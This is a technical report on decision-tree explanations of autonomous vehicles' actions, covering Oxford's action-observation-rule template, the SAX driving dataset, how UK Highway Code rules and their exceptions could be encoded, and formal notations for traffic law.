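# Decision trees that explain an autonomous vehicle's actions from what it observed and the road rules

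## What a tree-based driving explanation is

A tree-based driving explanation is a sentence that gives the reasons for an autonomous vehicle's action. A program assembles the sentence by following one path through a tree of conditions. An example is "The car stopped because the traffic light ahead is red and drivers must wait behind the line at a red light." "The car stopped" is the action, a high-level manoeuvre such as stopping, moving or changing lane. The red light is an observation, which describes a road user or signal by its class, what it is doing and where it is relative to the car. The duty to wait is a road rule, a legal or official requirement on drivers. Researchers call the vehicle whose actions they are explaining the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from other vehicles in the scene.

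The pattern comes from work by Daniel Omeiza and several co-authors at the University of Oxford between 2021 and 2023. Omeiza's doctoral thesis, *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2022), represents an explanation as an ordered list, E = ⟨A, O, R⟩, of actions (A), observations (O) and road rules (R). The program uses this list to fill the gaps in "The car … because … and …". The list can vary in length, so an explanation can leave out the rule.

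An explanation of this kind always covers only some of the factors behind an action. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), defines an explanation as information that gives, in an intelligible form, a reason or part of a reason for an outcome. The red-light sentence gives part of a reason, since it leaves out the car's speed, the distance to the line and the empty pavement, all of which may have affected the software's decision.

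### Where the observations, rules and actions come from

Driving software usually divides its work into stages. Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, list four:

- Perception finds the road surface and the objects on it, using cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses).
- Localisation works out where the vehicle is, mostly from satellite navigation.
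- Planning picks a route and decides how to behave towards the other road users along it.
- Control carries out the planned motion through the throttle, brakes and steering.

Omeiza matches the parts of an explanation to these stages. Perception supplies the observations, which he represents as a scene graph (a network of the objects in view and the relations between them). Planning supplies the road rules, because a planner must already treat them as constraints on what the vehicle may do. Control supplies the actions, each defined as the effect that signals such as brake pressure and steering angle have on the vehicle over a period of time. At the red light, perception supplies "traffic light, red, ahead", planning supplies the constraint that the vehicle must wait, and the standstill after braking is labelled "stop".

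In Omeiza's design, a separate component called the explainer receives data from all these stages and from the event data recorder, the vehicle's equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. A passenger could ask the explainer one question at a time, and an accident investigator could ask for a log covering a period of time.

All this applies to a modular vehicle, whose stages are separate enough for an explainer to read data from them. In 2022, Omeiza contrasted this design with the end-to-end design, in which a single neural network turns video frames into a trajectory and a speed. Such a network may not contain a list of road rules or an explicit record that the light is red. A tree-based explanation would then have to get its observations and rules from elsewhere, so it might cite a road rule correctly but misdescribe how the software chose the action.

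Even in a modular vehicle, the explainer works from the perception system's output. If the detection software mistakes a red shop sign for a traffic light, the explanation will read fluently but describe a traffic light that isn't there. Omeiza accepts this limit. He thinks high-level scene information is enough to help passengers understand the car, but an incident investigation would need the logic of the perception system itself, which his thesis does not cover.

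### Why the Oxford group chose a tree

Omeiza, Webb and colleagues proposed the tree in 2021 in *Towards Accountability*, which also tested different types of explanation on 101 people. The motive, which Omeiza's thesis explains at more length, was mostly dissatisfaction with two methods that other researchers were using.

One form of explanation is the heat map, which colours the parts of a camera image that most influenced a neural network's output. An engineer may find this useful, but a passenger sees a coloured patch over a junction and still has to work out what it means. Omeiza doubts that heat maps would convey a clear message to someone who needs to respond at once. He also cites earlier research in which heat-map methods produced spurious patterns.

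The other method produces text. Researchers train a neural network on driving videos that people have captioned with explanations, and the network learns to write similar captions for new videos. Passengers can read these easily. But the text generator is itself opaque, so one system that nobody can inspect is explaining another, which Omeiza calls a chicken-and-egg problem. He has a further objection: the people who wrote the training captions had no part in the driving. A generated caption may therefore be a good onlooker's guess and not the reason for the action. (The same worry applies to more recent explainers built on language models.)

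A tree largely addresses the complaint about opacity, since its conditions translate into ordinary words and an auditor can check which of them produced a given sentence. It does less about the reliance on onlookers' judgments. For Omeiza's own dataset, hired annotators marked which road users had influenced the driver. They had the driver's spoken commentary, which is better than video alone, but a tree can still pass on an annotator's guess even though its own reasoning is transparent.

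The other motive was accountability. The survey by Omeiza and colleagues illustrates this with the "Molly problem", a case from the International Telecommunication Union. A girl named Molly is crossing a road alone when a self-driving vehicle with nobody inside hits her, and there are no eyewitnesses. An account of what the vehicle observed and which rules and signs it acted on would give investigators clues to the cause.

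### Decision trees and random forests

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no tests that lead to an answer. Each test sits at a node, and the top node is the root. A test splits the cases that reach it into two groups, which go to different nodes below. A leaf is a node that has no test and holds an answer. The decision path is the sequence of conditions from the root to a leaf.

A small tree might have three tests. The root tests whether the light facing the ego vehicle is red. If it is, the path ends at a leaf marked "stop". If it isn't, the next test is whether a stationary vehicle is ahead in the ego vehicle's lane. If there is none, the leaf is "move". If there is one, the last test is whether the neighbouring lane is clear. The leaf is "change lane" if it is and "stop" if it isn't.

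Now suppose the light is green, a delivery van is standing in the car's lane and the next lane is clear. The path runs through all three tests to "change lane" and converts almost directly into a sentence: "The car changed lane because the light was not red, a vehicle was standing in its lane and the next lane was clear." This sentence is readable but falls short of the Oxford template in two ways. It includes the light, which hardly anyone would mention, so a further step is needed to select the conditions worth stating. It also contains no road rule, because none of the tests was about a rule.

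Nobody has to write the tests by hand. A learning algorithm can start from recorded situations in which the action is known, try out many possible tests and keep the one that best separates the actions. A common yardstick is entropy, which measures in bits how mixed a group is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the group with action i. Say there are eight recorded situations, four "stop" and four "move". Their entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two actions. A test for a red light puts three of the stops on one side and leaves one stop and four moves on the other. The entropies of the two groups are 0 and about 0.72 bits, or 0.45 bits on average once each group counts in proportion to its size. The test has removed about 0.55 bits, and the algorithm prefers it to any test that removes less.

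The algorithm then repeats the procedure inside each group, until every situation in a group has the same action or further splits stop improving the predictions. A tree that grows too deep starts to fit chance details of the recordings, so designers limit its depth or prune branches afterwards. Deep trees also produce long explanations, because a path with thirty tests gives a sentence with up to thirty conditions. Omeiza notes that keeping explanations short is still difficult when the tree is deep.

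A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote. If 60 out of 100 trees reach "stop" and 40 reach "move", the forest's output is "stop". Unlike the output of a single tree, this output does not come from one path. Omeiza does not consider a forest interpretable in itself, though he considers it more transparent than a deep neural network. His method explains a forest's output by choosing one of the trees that voted for the winning action and reading the path through that tree. The 60 trees may have reached "stop" through quite different conditions, but the passenger hears only the conditions from the chosen tree.

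### What, why, why not and what if

Omeiza sorts the different questions people can ask about the same manoeuvre into four types. The examples here all concern a car waiting at a red light with an empty road beyond it.

| Type | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What | What is the car doing? | The car is waiting. |
| Why (factual) | Why did the car stop? | The car stopped because the light ahead is red and drivers must wait at a red light. |
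| Why not (contrastive) | Why did the car not keep moving? | The car did not keep moving because the light ahead is red. |
| What if (counterfactual) | What would have to change for the car to move? | The car would move if the light were not red. |

Omeiza treats the last three as causal and "what" as only a report of the vehicle's state. His own examples don't always follow this distinction. In one "what" explanation, for a near miss, the car stops "to avoid a collision with the green vehicle", which most people would take as a reason.

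"Why" and "why not" are different questions when the car had several alternatives, though they look the same at a red light. In the delivery van example, the small tree's output was "change lane". If a passenger asks why the car did not carry straight on, the relevant condition is the van. If she asks why it did not stop behind the van, the relevant condition is the clear lane beside it. The action and the decision path are identical in both cases, but the alternative she names determines which condition answers her question.

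Omeiza uses "what if" in three senses. In his list of question types, the person asking supplies a changed circumstance and wants to know what the vehicle would do. In the templates for his user study, the explanation gives the outcome of an action ("if we do this, that will happen"). In his algorithm for driving actions, the input is a different action, and the program searches the tree for the conditions that would lead to it. The table and the rest of this report use the third sense, in which a what-if explanation states what would have to change for the vehicle to take a different action.

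### The scene tree, the surrogate tree and the tree policy

The word "tree" has three different meanings in this area, and most confusion about the method comes from assuming that one kind of tree has a property that belongs to another.

The Oxford group proposed the scene tree in 2021. A program builds it for a single driving scene from the observations in the scene graph, the applicable road rules and the actions, then traverses it to collect the entries for E = ⟨A, O, R⟩. Different traversals give different types of explanation. Omeiza also suggests assessing accountability by reading the outcome of each path, including those the vehicle did not take. The scene tree is the one that puts a road rule into the explanation. It does not have to predict anything, because the program already has the action when it builds the tree.

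A surrogate tree is a decision tree or forest that researchers train to imitate a driver or driving system and use only for explanation. For example, Omeiza, Jirotka and colleagues (2022) trained tree models on annotated video to imitate a vehicle's behaviour. In his thesis, Omeiza trained and tested a random forest on 2,755 records, each representing one video frame. Its inputs are the most influential road user in the ego vehicle's lane, in the oncoming lane and in the neighbouring same-direction lane, plus the state of the traffic light and the vehicle's next planned manoeuvre. Its output is one of four actions: stop, move, change lane left or change lane right.

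None of those inputs is a road rule. The forest can support "The car stopped because the light is red", but none of its paths contains a rule to fill in the second half of the template, "and [road rule]", so any rule would have to come from outside the forest.

A driving instructor drove the vehicle in those recordings around London, so the forest imitates a person rather than an autonomous vehicle. Omeiza argues that the method would transfer to autonomous vehicles because the same driving rules apply to human and automated drivers, and because developers often train driving models on human driving. These are reasonable grounds for trying the method on an autonomous vehicle, but they don't show that it works on one. He calls the explanations "approximate" because he cannot guarantee that a stand-in model is faithful to the system it replaces.

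A tree policy is a decision tree that chooses the vehicle's actions. Its decision path shows how it chose each action, whereas a surrogate tree's path may differ from the reasoning of the system that drives. A tree policy can still receive false observations from perception, and a large tree can still be unreadable.

None of the trees that Omeiza uses to explain driving actions is a tree policy. The closest models in his thesis are tree-based models that estimate collision risk from quantities such as relative speed and distance. When such a model is a single tree, the path through it shows exactly how it produced the estimate. But the tree only outputs a risk value for a planner to use and does not choose the vehicle's action.

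## Turning a road scene into inputs for the tree

The Oxford researchers train their decision trees on a table in which each row describes one video frame and each column holds something a passenger would recognise, such as the colour of the traffic light. A tree could instead test the brightness of single pixels in a camera image, but a path made of such tests would explain nothing to a passenger. Filling in a row requires finding the road users in the frame, describing each in a standard way, deciding which ones matter and entering those in the right columns. Hired annotators found and described the road users in the Oxford recordings, but on an autonomous vehicle the perception system would have to do that work.

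### Class, action and position

Omeiza writes an observation as

O = ⟨C, X, P⟩

where C is the class, X the action and P the position. "Cyclist, moving away, ego lane" is a complete observation. A vehicle can be stopped, moving away, moving towards the ego vehicle, turning, changing lane or crossing from one side. For a traffic light, the colour takes the place of the action. Houses and other things whose state never changes don't count.

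The position is usually the name of a lane. The ego lane is the one the ego vehicle is in. The incoming lane carries traffic in the opposite direction, so in the UK it is on the right. An outgoing lane carries traffic in the same direction as the ego vehicle and may be on either side of it. The scheme also has names for junctions, crossings, pavements, cycle lanes, car parks and bus stops. A program can easily turn labels such as "vehicle, stopped, ego lane" into a clause without a language model.

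### The driving instructor's commentary

An earlier driving dataset already labelled road users in much this way. The Oxford group's further reason for doing so came from listening to a driver. Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022) had an advanced driving instructor drive a research vehicle around London for *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*. He had experience of commentary driving, in which drivers say aloud what they see and intend to do. Microphones in the cabin recorded him while cameras recorded the road.

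The researchers then picked three one-hour videos and watched them repeatedly. These contained 87 stops, 31 lane changes to the right, 29 to the left and many straight moves. The instructor usually began with an observation, then announced his plan, sometimes with the road rule behind it, and made general remarks once the car was moving steadily. When several things happened at once, he mentioned only the most relevant. He tended to describe each road user he mentioned by its type, action and position on the road.

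This pattern directly shaped the encoding. Type, action and place became the observation, and the announced plan became a separate input. Because the instructor tended to pick out what mattered, each lane contributes one road user to the table. Some of his remarks did not fit this scheme. He explained one decision by the size of his vehicle, saying that he might have gone for the gap in a little sports car. Another time he left room for a vehicle at the roadside because it might pull out, although it had not yet done so.

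One instructor with a trained way of talking is a narrow basis for a general encoding. *NARRATE* (Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected explanations from 35 people, including five instructors, who drove a set route in Brisbane. The results support part of the Oxford scheme, since 89% of the explanations given in the car mentioned something the driver had noticed. But in about 69%, the driver also anticipated a future state or risk, such as a car behind that might not stop in time. That figure depends on how strictly the drivers' words are interpreted. In a sample that three annotators checked, two found anticipation in 72% and 60% of cases, and the third in only 13%. Even so, anticipation seems common enough to matter, and the Oxford table has no column for what another road user might do next.

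### The SAX dataset

The London recordings became the SAX dataset, which covers 9.5 hours of driving and is named after the project Sense-Assess-eXplain. Annotators who knew how to drive marked the events in which the ego vehicle changed its behaviour or the instructor commented on something. They drew 35,729 boxes around road users and signals and attached 115,476 labels to them. About half the boxes are around cars, while 628 are around cyclists, 80 are around emergency vehicles, and eight are in a category for roadblocks and other objects that fit nowhere else.

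Each box is labelled with the road user's class, action and position. An influence tag records whether the road user affected what the ego vehicle did, a mention tag records whether the instructor spoke about it, and a third label gives the type of road. Omeiza's team also linked the boxes to the transcribed commentary and to data from the vehicle's internal network. The team members met regularly to check one another's work.

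The influence tag matters most for explanation because it is a claim about what caused the car's action. *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (Kühn, Omeiza and Kunze, 2023) describes how a program selected the tagged road users and wrote standard sentences about them, such as "Car is stopping because pedestrian is crossing on ego's lane". Omeiza scored the tree's explanations against these sentences.

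The SAX explanations are very uniform. Those for the 491 driving sequences that Kühn and colleagues used have a vocabulary of 34 words, compared with 1,668 in BDD-X, an older dataset captioned by onlookers. When they trained the same kind of captioning network on each dataset, its explanations had a BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a reference sentence, of 41.1% on SAX and 0.3% on BDD-X. They attribute the difference mainly to SAX's structured wording. The network often wrote grammatical SAX explanations with the wrong meaning, so a high BLEU score on such uniform sentences is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

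### One scene as one row

To train the tree, Omeiza reduced all these labels to five inputs and a target, the ego vehicle's action. One scene from the London recordings shows how this works. The ego vehicle is stopping behind a stationary vehicle at a red light, and its plan is to go straight on. If the other two lanes are empty, the row looks like this:

| Column | What it holds | Entry |
|---|---|---|
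| Ego lane | Most influential road user in the ego vehicle's lane, with its action | Vehicle, stopped |
| Incoming lane | The same for the lane with oncoming traffic | Empty |
| Outgoing lane | The same for a neighbouring lane in the same direction | Empty |
| Traffic light | Colour of the light | Red |
| Ego plan | The ego vehicle's next manoeuvre | Move |
| Ego action (target) | What the ego vehicle is doing now | Stop |

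From this scene, the explainer produced "Traffic light is not green on ego's lane, so ego stops". The stationary vehicle was in the row, but a later filtering step dropped it.

The entries go into the table as numbers because a standard tree tests whether a value is above or below a threshold. If "vehicle stopped" is 1, "pedestrian crossing" is 2 and "vehicle moving" is 3, a test for "below 2.5" groups the stopped vehicle with the crossing pedestrian. That grouping is sensible only because someone happened to list the entries in that order. With a different order, the same test could group things that have nothing in common, and the program would still have to describe the test in English.

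### What the row leaves out

Each lane contributes one road user to the row, however many are in it. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a stopped van and both are in the ego lane, only one is included. Omeiza keeps the one that influenced the driver most, which he says depends on size and proximity. In the recordings, annotators knew what the driver did and had his commentary to help them when they judged influence. If that judgement decides which road user goes into the row, part of the explanation is settled before the tree is used. An autonomous vehicle would not have these annotations, so its software would need its own rule for picking the dominant road user, and that rule might pick a different one.

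The row also has no distances or speeds. A red light 5 metres ahead and one 80 metres ahead give the same entry, though a car would brake for the first and might still be cruising towards the second. The instructor's remarks show that gaps affected his decisions, and Omeiza and colleagues suggest adding relative distances in later work. The row doesn't record sides either. A single "outgoing lane" column can't show which side the free lane is on, even though the tree has to distinguish left lane changes from right ones.

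The inputs leave out fixed objects altogether. In one published example, the ego vehicle moved into the left lane and soon had to move back to the right because the lane ran into roadside buildings. The inputs had no column for the buildings, and the generated explanation was that the car moved left because its next goal was to move right, which is close to nonsense. The leaf entropy was zero, meaning that every training example in that leaf had the same action, so this explanation had the highest possible confidence by the method's own measure.

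The plan column in that example is odd because the SAX table fills it with the ego vehicle's next action, taken from later in the same recording. A driver who pulls out to the right around a parked car will often return to the left, so a tree can learn to recognise the first lane change by the second without learning anything about the parked car. The prediction may then be correct, but the explanation would give the return as the reason for pulling out. A working autonomous vehicle could legitimately fill this column from its planner, but unlike the "plans" in the training data, those manoeuvres might never happen.

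### When perception gets the scene wrong

People labelled the SAX videos, so the forest's published accuracy was measured on rows without a detection system's errors. On the road, those errors would enter the row and then the explanation. Their harm depends on which entry in the row is wrong.

If the perception system labels a van as a bus, the predicted action may stay the same and only the noun in the explanation may be wrong. In a later simulator study, Omeiza used templates such as "Stopping because [actor type] is crossing my lane", filled in with the perception system's label. Using "vehicle" for both would hide this mistake from passengers without correcting it. If the system classifies a red light as green, the car may drive on and the explanation may cite a green light. The explanation would then accurately report the input the car acted on, even though that input was wrong about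 the road. A missed pedestrian is worse for an investigator, because an empty entry looks the same whether the lane was clear or the detector failed.

Leaf entropy doesn't reflect any of this. The program calculates it from the training examples in the leaf, so a misread light can lead to a leaf with zero entropy. Recording the detector's confidence would require a separate column, which the SAX table doesn't have.

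A partial remedy is to make each claim traceable. *Information Coordination as a Bridge* (2026) describes a language-model explainer that must cite the identifier of an object in the structured scene for every factual statement. An investigator could follow the identifier back to the detection and compare it with the image. This makes errors easier to find but doesn't prevent them, because a false detection also has an identifier. A tree-based explainer could store the same identifiers beside each row.

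### Encodings that keep more

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 keep much of the information that the five columns drop. Most use some form of scene graph. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) points out that what belongs in the graph depends on the task. *GraphPilot* (2025) builds a graph for each time step as input to a language-based driving model. The graph can hold any number of road users, with links that record how close they are to each other and which is beside or ahead of which. Another link connects a traffic light to the lane it controls, so a red light for the turning lane need not be mistaken for a reason to stop when the car is going straight.

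*CASCADE* (Schmalfuss, Paschalidou and colleagues, 2026) adds time and cause. Its annotators marked when each action starts and ends, included signs, cones and debris, and linked actions to their causes. In the red-light scene, such links could show that the ego vehicle stopped because the vehicle ahead stopped, and that the vehicle ahead stopped because of the light. The SAX row contains both facts but doesn't connect them. Chains of two or more links occur in 28% of the 2,066 clips, but the share on ordinary roads is probably lower because the researchers chose clips for their complexity. An expert takes between half an hour and two hours to annotate a 20-second clip. Positions are still coarse (in front, behind, left or right), and the causes are human judgements, as in SAX.

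Other designs keep a flat list but choose its contents differently. *Commit2Drive* (2026) lists up to six of the nearest objects within 40 metres, including traffic cones and signs, and records whether the traffic light affects the ego vehicle. Choosing by distance doesn't require working out afterwards what influenced the driver, but nearby cones could fill the list and exclude a more distant ambulance. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) starts from the UK's Highway Code. It identifies the facts that the selected rules depend on and uses a vision-language model to get a yes-or-no answer for each from the image. Speed and following distance are supplied separately as numbers.

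A short list would suit a decision tree better than a graph, because a tree needs the same columns in every row and the number of nodes in a graph changes with the traffic. Listing the class, action, lane and distance of six objects would take 24 columns, whereas the Oxford table uses three. Most combinations of values in those 24 columns would never occur in Omeiza's 2,755 rows.

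## Putting road rules into the tree

The Oxford template has a place for a road rule, but rules are harder to encode than observations. "Vehicle, stopped, ego lane" describes something a camera can detect. A traffic law usually combines a general duty with a list of exceptions, and some of its terms, such as "safe", require judgement. Another law may require the opposite action at the same moment. Where the designer puts the rule affects how much of this complexity appears in the explanation.

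### A test, a label or a separate checker

A designer can make a road rule a test inside the tree. At a red light, one node would test whether a signal requires the car to wait, and its "yes" branch would lead to "stop". The rule is then a condition on the decision path, so the program can cite it just as it cites an observation. The software needs every fact the rule depends on, and it has to resolve any exceptions before continuing along the path.

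Labelling a branch takes much less work. The designer attaches text such as "drivers must obey traffic lights" to the red-light branch, and the program copies that text into any sentence whose path includes the branch. The designer can add labels to a finished tree without retraining it. But the program doesn't evaluate the rule, so the sentence will cite the traffic-light rule even if a police officer is waving the car through and it has stopped for a pedestrian. The scene tree in Omeiza's thesis seems to use rules more as labels than as tests. He describes the traversal as collecting the entries for E = ⟨A, O, R⟩, with the planner supplying the rules, and doesn't describe it as working through a rule's exceptions.

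The rule can also stay outside the tree, in a checker that receives the scene and the chosen action and reports any breach. *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) proposes a framework with a regulatory component and a separate component that produces explanations. The regulatory component would put the driving software through a set of safety tests, and a regulator might require it to pass 90% of them. The results would show how the software performs in general, but a passenger who asks about one manoeuvre needs a checker that runs on that manoeuvre. The framework is a design proposal, and its case study is a hypothetical collision at a junction.

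A checker works with any driving system, including a neural network that contains no explicit rules. However, several actions are often lawful at once, and a passenger cannot learn from the checker why the car took one of them rather than another.

### Rule 129 as nested conditions

A single road rule can contain several conditions and exceptions. In the UK, Rule 129 in The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* covers double white lines where the line nearer to the driver is solid. Drivers must not cross or straddle that line unless it is safe and they need to enter adjoining premises or a side road. They may also cross it "if necessary, provided the road is clear" to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a bicycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 mph or less.

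Suppose the delivery van from the earlier example is standing on such a road, and the ego vehicle would have to cross the line to get past. A designer could turn the Code's wording into these conditions:

1. If the nearer line is not solid, Rule 129 does not apply.
2. If the manoeuvre would not cross or straddle the line, it complies.
3. If crossing would not be safe, the rule forbids it.
4. If crossing is safe and necessary to pass the stationary van, the rule permits it.
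5. If none of the listed exceptions fits, the rule forbids crossing.

The fourth condition covers only one exception, and the Code lists fewer exceptions than the law does. The law, set out in *The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016*, requires drivers to keep the solid line on their right, with eight exceptions that each apply only if crossing is both safe and necessary.

| Reason for crossing | Further conditions in the regulations | In Rule 129? |
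|---|---|---|
| To enter adjacent land, premises or a joining road | The vehicle enters from its own side of the road | Yes |
| To pass a stationary vehicle | None | Yes |
| Circumstances outside the driver's control | None | No |
| To avoid an accident | None | No |
| To pass a road maintenance vehicle | In use, at most 10 mph, showing a prescribed sign at the rear | Yes, but only the speed limit |
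| To pass a pedal cycle | At most 10 mph | Yes |
| To pass a horse | Ridden or led, at most 10 mph | Yes, but only the speed limit |
| To follow a direction from a uniformed police or traffic officer, or a traffic warden | None | No |

A tree built from Rule 129 alone would therefore report a breach when a car crossed the line to avoid a head-on collision. The Highway Code and the regulations can also differ after one is amended. In July 2020, an amendment to the regulations for England added electric scooters used in official trials to the list of exceptions, alongside pedal cycles, but the Code's *Updates* page lists no change to Rule 129 since August 2019. The Code is the better source for the wording passengers hear, but the program should take its conditions from the regulations and store the paragraph number with the explanation.

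The Oxford table lacks the data needed for either version. It has no column for road markings, and it records that a cyclist is moving but not how fast. The car may cross the line to pass a cyclist riding at 8 mph but not one riding at 14 mph, and a tree that uses this table cannot distinguish the two cases.

### How exceptions multiply the branches

Each exception needs at least two tests. One checks whether the circumstance exists, such as a stationary vehicle to pass, and the other checks whether it makes crossing necessary. If both succeed, the path ends at "permitted". If either fails, the tree must go on to the next exception, because another may apply. The branches of a tree never rejoin, so the tree needs two copies of everything that follows, one for each test that can fail.

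Let L(n) be the number of leaves needed for n exceptions. With no exceptions there is one leaf, "forbidden", and each further exception adds a "permitted" leaf and doubles the rest:

L(n) = 1 + 2L(n − 1), with L(0) = 1, which gives L(n) = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1

The tree needs 3 leaves to cover one exception, 7 to cover two, and 511 to cover the eight in the regulations. These counts exclude the speed limits, the sign on the maintenance vehicle and all other road rules.

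The tree shrinks to 17 leaves if the designer assumes that only one exception can be relevant at a time, but that assumption can easily be false. Suppose the van is about to drive off, so passing it isn't necessary, but a police officer directs the car round it. A tree that tests for a stationary vehicle first would stop at "forbidden" because passing is unnecessary, and would never reach the test for an officer's direction.

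A better solution is to evaluate the exceptions outside the tree and give the tree the result as a single input, such as "solid line, crossing permitted, police direction". The tree stays small, and the explanation can still name the exception. But the legal reasoning happens in another program, so an auditor who reads only the decision path will not see it.

### "Safe", "necessary" and "clear"

Some of the conditions, such as whether passing is "safe", have no definite test, and the obvious remedy is to define them with numbers. If the ego vehicle would take six seconds to pass the van at 15 mph, it would cover about 40 metres. An oncoming car that might be doing 30 mph would cover about 80 metres in that time, so "safe" requires at least 120 metres of clear road, plus a margin. If oncoming traffic might be doing 60 mph, the minimum rises to about 200 metres before the margin.

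An explanation can then state that the car crossed because the road was clear for 150 metres, which an investigator can check against the recording, whereas she could not check "because it was safe". The designer chose that number, not Parliament, and a court could still find that 150 metres was too little on a wet evening. The Highway Code gives no figure for "safe" in Rule 129, though it does give figures in some other rules. Rule 126, for example, advises a gap of at least two seconds behind the vehicle in front on high-speed roads, at least double that in the wet and up to ten times as much on ice.

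The measurement used for "clear" also has to match what the word means. "No oncoming vehicle detected within 150 metres" can be true just before a blind bend. The instructor in the London recordings used what Omeiza and colleagues call the limit point, the farthest point to which a driver has an uninterrupted view of the road surface. An encoding of "clear" should record how far the sensors can see as well as whether they have detected anything.

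"Necessary" is harder still. Passing the van is arguably necessary if its driver has gone to deliver a sofa, but not if he is about to pull away. The two cases differ in what will happen next, which the Oxford row doesn't record. A designer could count passing as necessary after a fixed wait, say 20 seconds, but the law doesn't specify one.

Some designers may prefer to give the tree the planner's output as an input, in a "safe to cross" column. This avoids a second, possibly inconsistent definition of "safe to cross". But it makes the explanation to the passenger nearly circular, since the reason given for the planner's decision that crossing is safe is that same decision.

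### When two rules seem to conflict

A car waiting at a red light may have an ambulance behind it with its siren on. A decision tree could contain both "wait at a red light" and "make way for emergency vehicles", and the order of the tests would determine which rule the car follows. If the ambulance test came first, the car would cross the stop line, with the emergency vehicle rule as the explanation.

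The conflict between letting an ambulance pass and stopping at a red light came from shortening Rule 219 and losing its last clause. The full text resolves most of it. Rule 219, in The Highway Code's *Road users requiring extra care (204 to 225)*, advises drivers to "take appropriate action to let it pass, while complying with all traffic signs". Rule 109 also requires them to obey all traffic light signals. The car may pull to the side if there is room, but it should stay behind the line. A good explanation would be: "The car has not moved forward for the ambulance because the light is red, and drivers must obey a red light even when making way."

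A compliance checker can make the same mistake. One of the safety requirements that Atakishiyev and colleagues list is that an autonomous car does not block the route of an emergency vehicle. Applied literally, this requirement would count against the car at the red light.

Other conflicts remain after a careful reading. Rule 105 requires drivers to obey signals given by police officers, and Rule 109 requires them to obey traffic lights. If an officer beckons the car through a red light, both rules apply and their wording doesn't establish which takes priority, so the designer has to find the answer elsewhere in the law. In the white-line regulations, the priority is explicit because an officer's direction is one of the eight exceptions.

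The regulations that restrict crossing the double white lines also prohibit stopping beside them. If a bus is coming the other way, the ego vehicle may not cross the line to pass the delivery van, and the stopping ban appears to rule out waiting behind it. Waiting is lawful only because the stopping ban also has exceptions, including one for a driver who cannot proceed because of circumstances outside his control. A program that encoded both prohibitions without the exceptions would classify every available action as illegal.

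### Formal notations for traffic rules

Several notations handle time, priority and exceptions better than a tree does. A program written in one of them could serve as the separate checker or compute the single input described above.

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for time. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, used it for German motorway rules. In that style, the white-line rule becomes

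G(cross → safe ∧ ⋁ᵢ (eᵢ ∧ nᵢ))

where G means "at every moment", → means "only if" here, ∧ means "and", and ⋁ᵢ means "for at least one i". The term eᵢ states that the circumstance in exception i exists, and nᵢ that crossing is necessary because of it. The formula is true of a drive if, whenever the car is across the line, crossing is safe and at least one exception holds.

The time operators matter because a tree usually tests a single frame, while many rules refer to the past or the future. Under Rule 128, drivers may cross double white lines to overtake when the line nearest them is broken, but only if they will finish before a solid line begins. The motorway rules of Maierhofer and colleagues include one that depends on the past. A driver must keep a safe distance, but if another car has just cut in, the formula allows some time to restore the gap. Temporal logic can express both conditions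 directly, but its basic result is only true or false, so a program must still find which part of the formula failed before it can explain a breach.

Rulebooks deal with priority. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, treat each rule r as a function that gives a possible course of action a score for how badly it violates the rule, with zero for full compliance. Designers then rank the rules. Course x is at least as good as course y when

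for every r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

In words, x may do worse than y on a rule only if it does better on a more important one.

At the red light, waiting delays the ambulance by 20 seconds, while rolling two metres over the line lets it through. Waiting scores 0 on the traffic-light rule and 20 on the ambulance rule. Rolling forward scores 2 and 0. If the traffic-light rule ranks higher, waiting is the better choice despite its worse score on the ambulance rule. The program compares scores only within the same rule, so it never has to convert seconds and metres into a common unit. The higher-ranked rule that decided the choice also explains it. If designers leave two rules unranked, the rulebook may not determine which of two actions is better, but this exposes a conflict that the order of tests in a tree would have hidden.

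Ranking is less natural for exceptions. Passing a parked van is not more important than obeying the white line, since the law simply does not prohibit that crossing. Defeasible logic represents this more closely. It has default rules that hold unless a stronger rule defeats them:

r₁: cross ⇒ forbidden
r₂: cross, safe, stationary vehicle, necessary ⇒ ¬forbidden
r₂ > r₁

The arrow ⇒ means "normally implies", ¬ means "not", and the last line makes r₂ stronger. When the car crosses the line, the program concludes by default that crossing is forbidden. If it can also establish all the conditions of r₂, the exception defeats the default. If it can't, perhaps because the detector missed the van, the prohibition stands.

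In this notation, the eight exceptions take nine rules and eight priorities, compared with 511 leaves in the tree. If Parliament adds an exception, the programmer adds one rule without changing the others. In *Traffic Rules Compliance Checking of Automated Vehicle Maneuvers*, Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2023) encoded Queensland's traffic rules in a version of defeasible logic that also represents obligations and permissions. This notation seems the best of the three for an explainer, because its reasoning already has a form a passenger would understand: "Cars may not normally cross this line, but they may do so to pass a stationary vehicle."

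The vagueness remains in all of these notations because each represents "safe" as a single symbol, and somebody still has to decide when it is true.

### Language models as translators of traffic law

Writing such formulas by hand requires someone who knows both the law and the logic, and every country has its own rules. Language models can make this less work. In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) prompt a model to translate traffic rules step by step into temporal logic, and they intend a person to check the output. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) breaks Highway Code rules down into yes-or-no facts, which are closer than temporal logic to the tests in a tree. Language models can also write entire driving trees.

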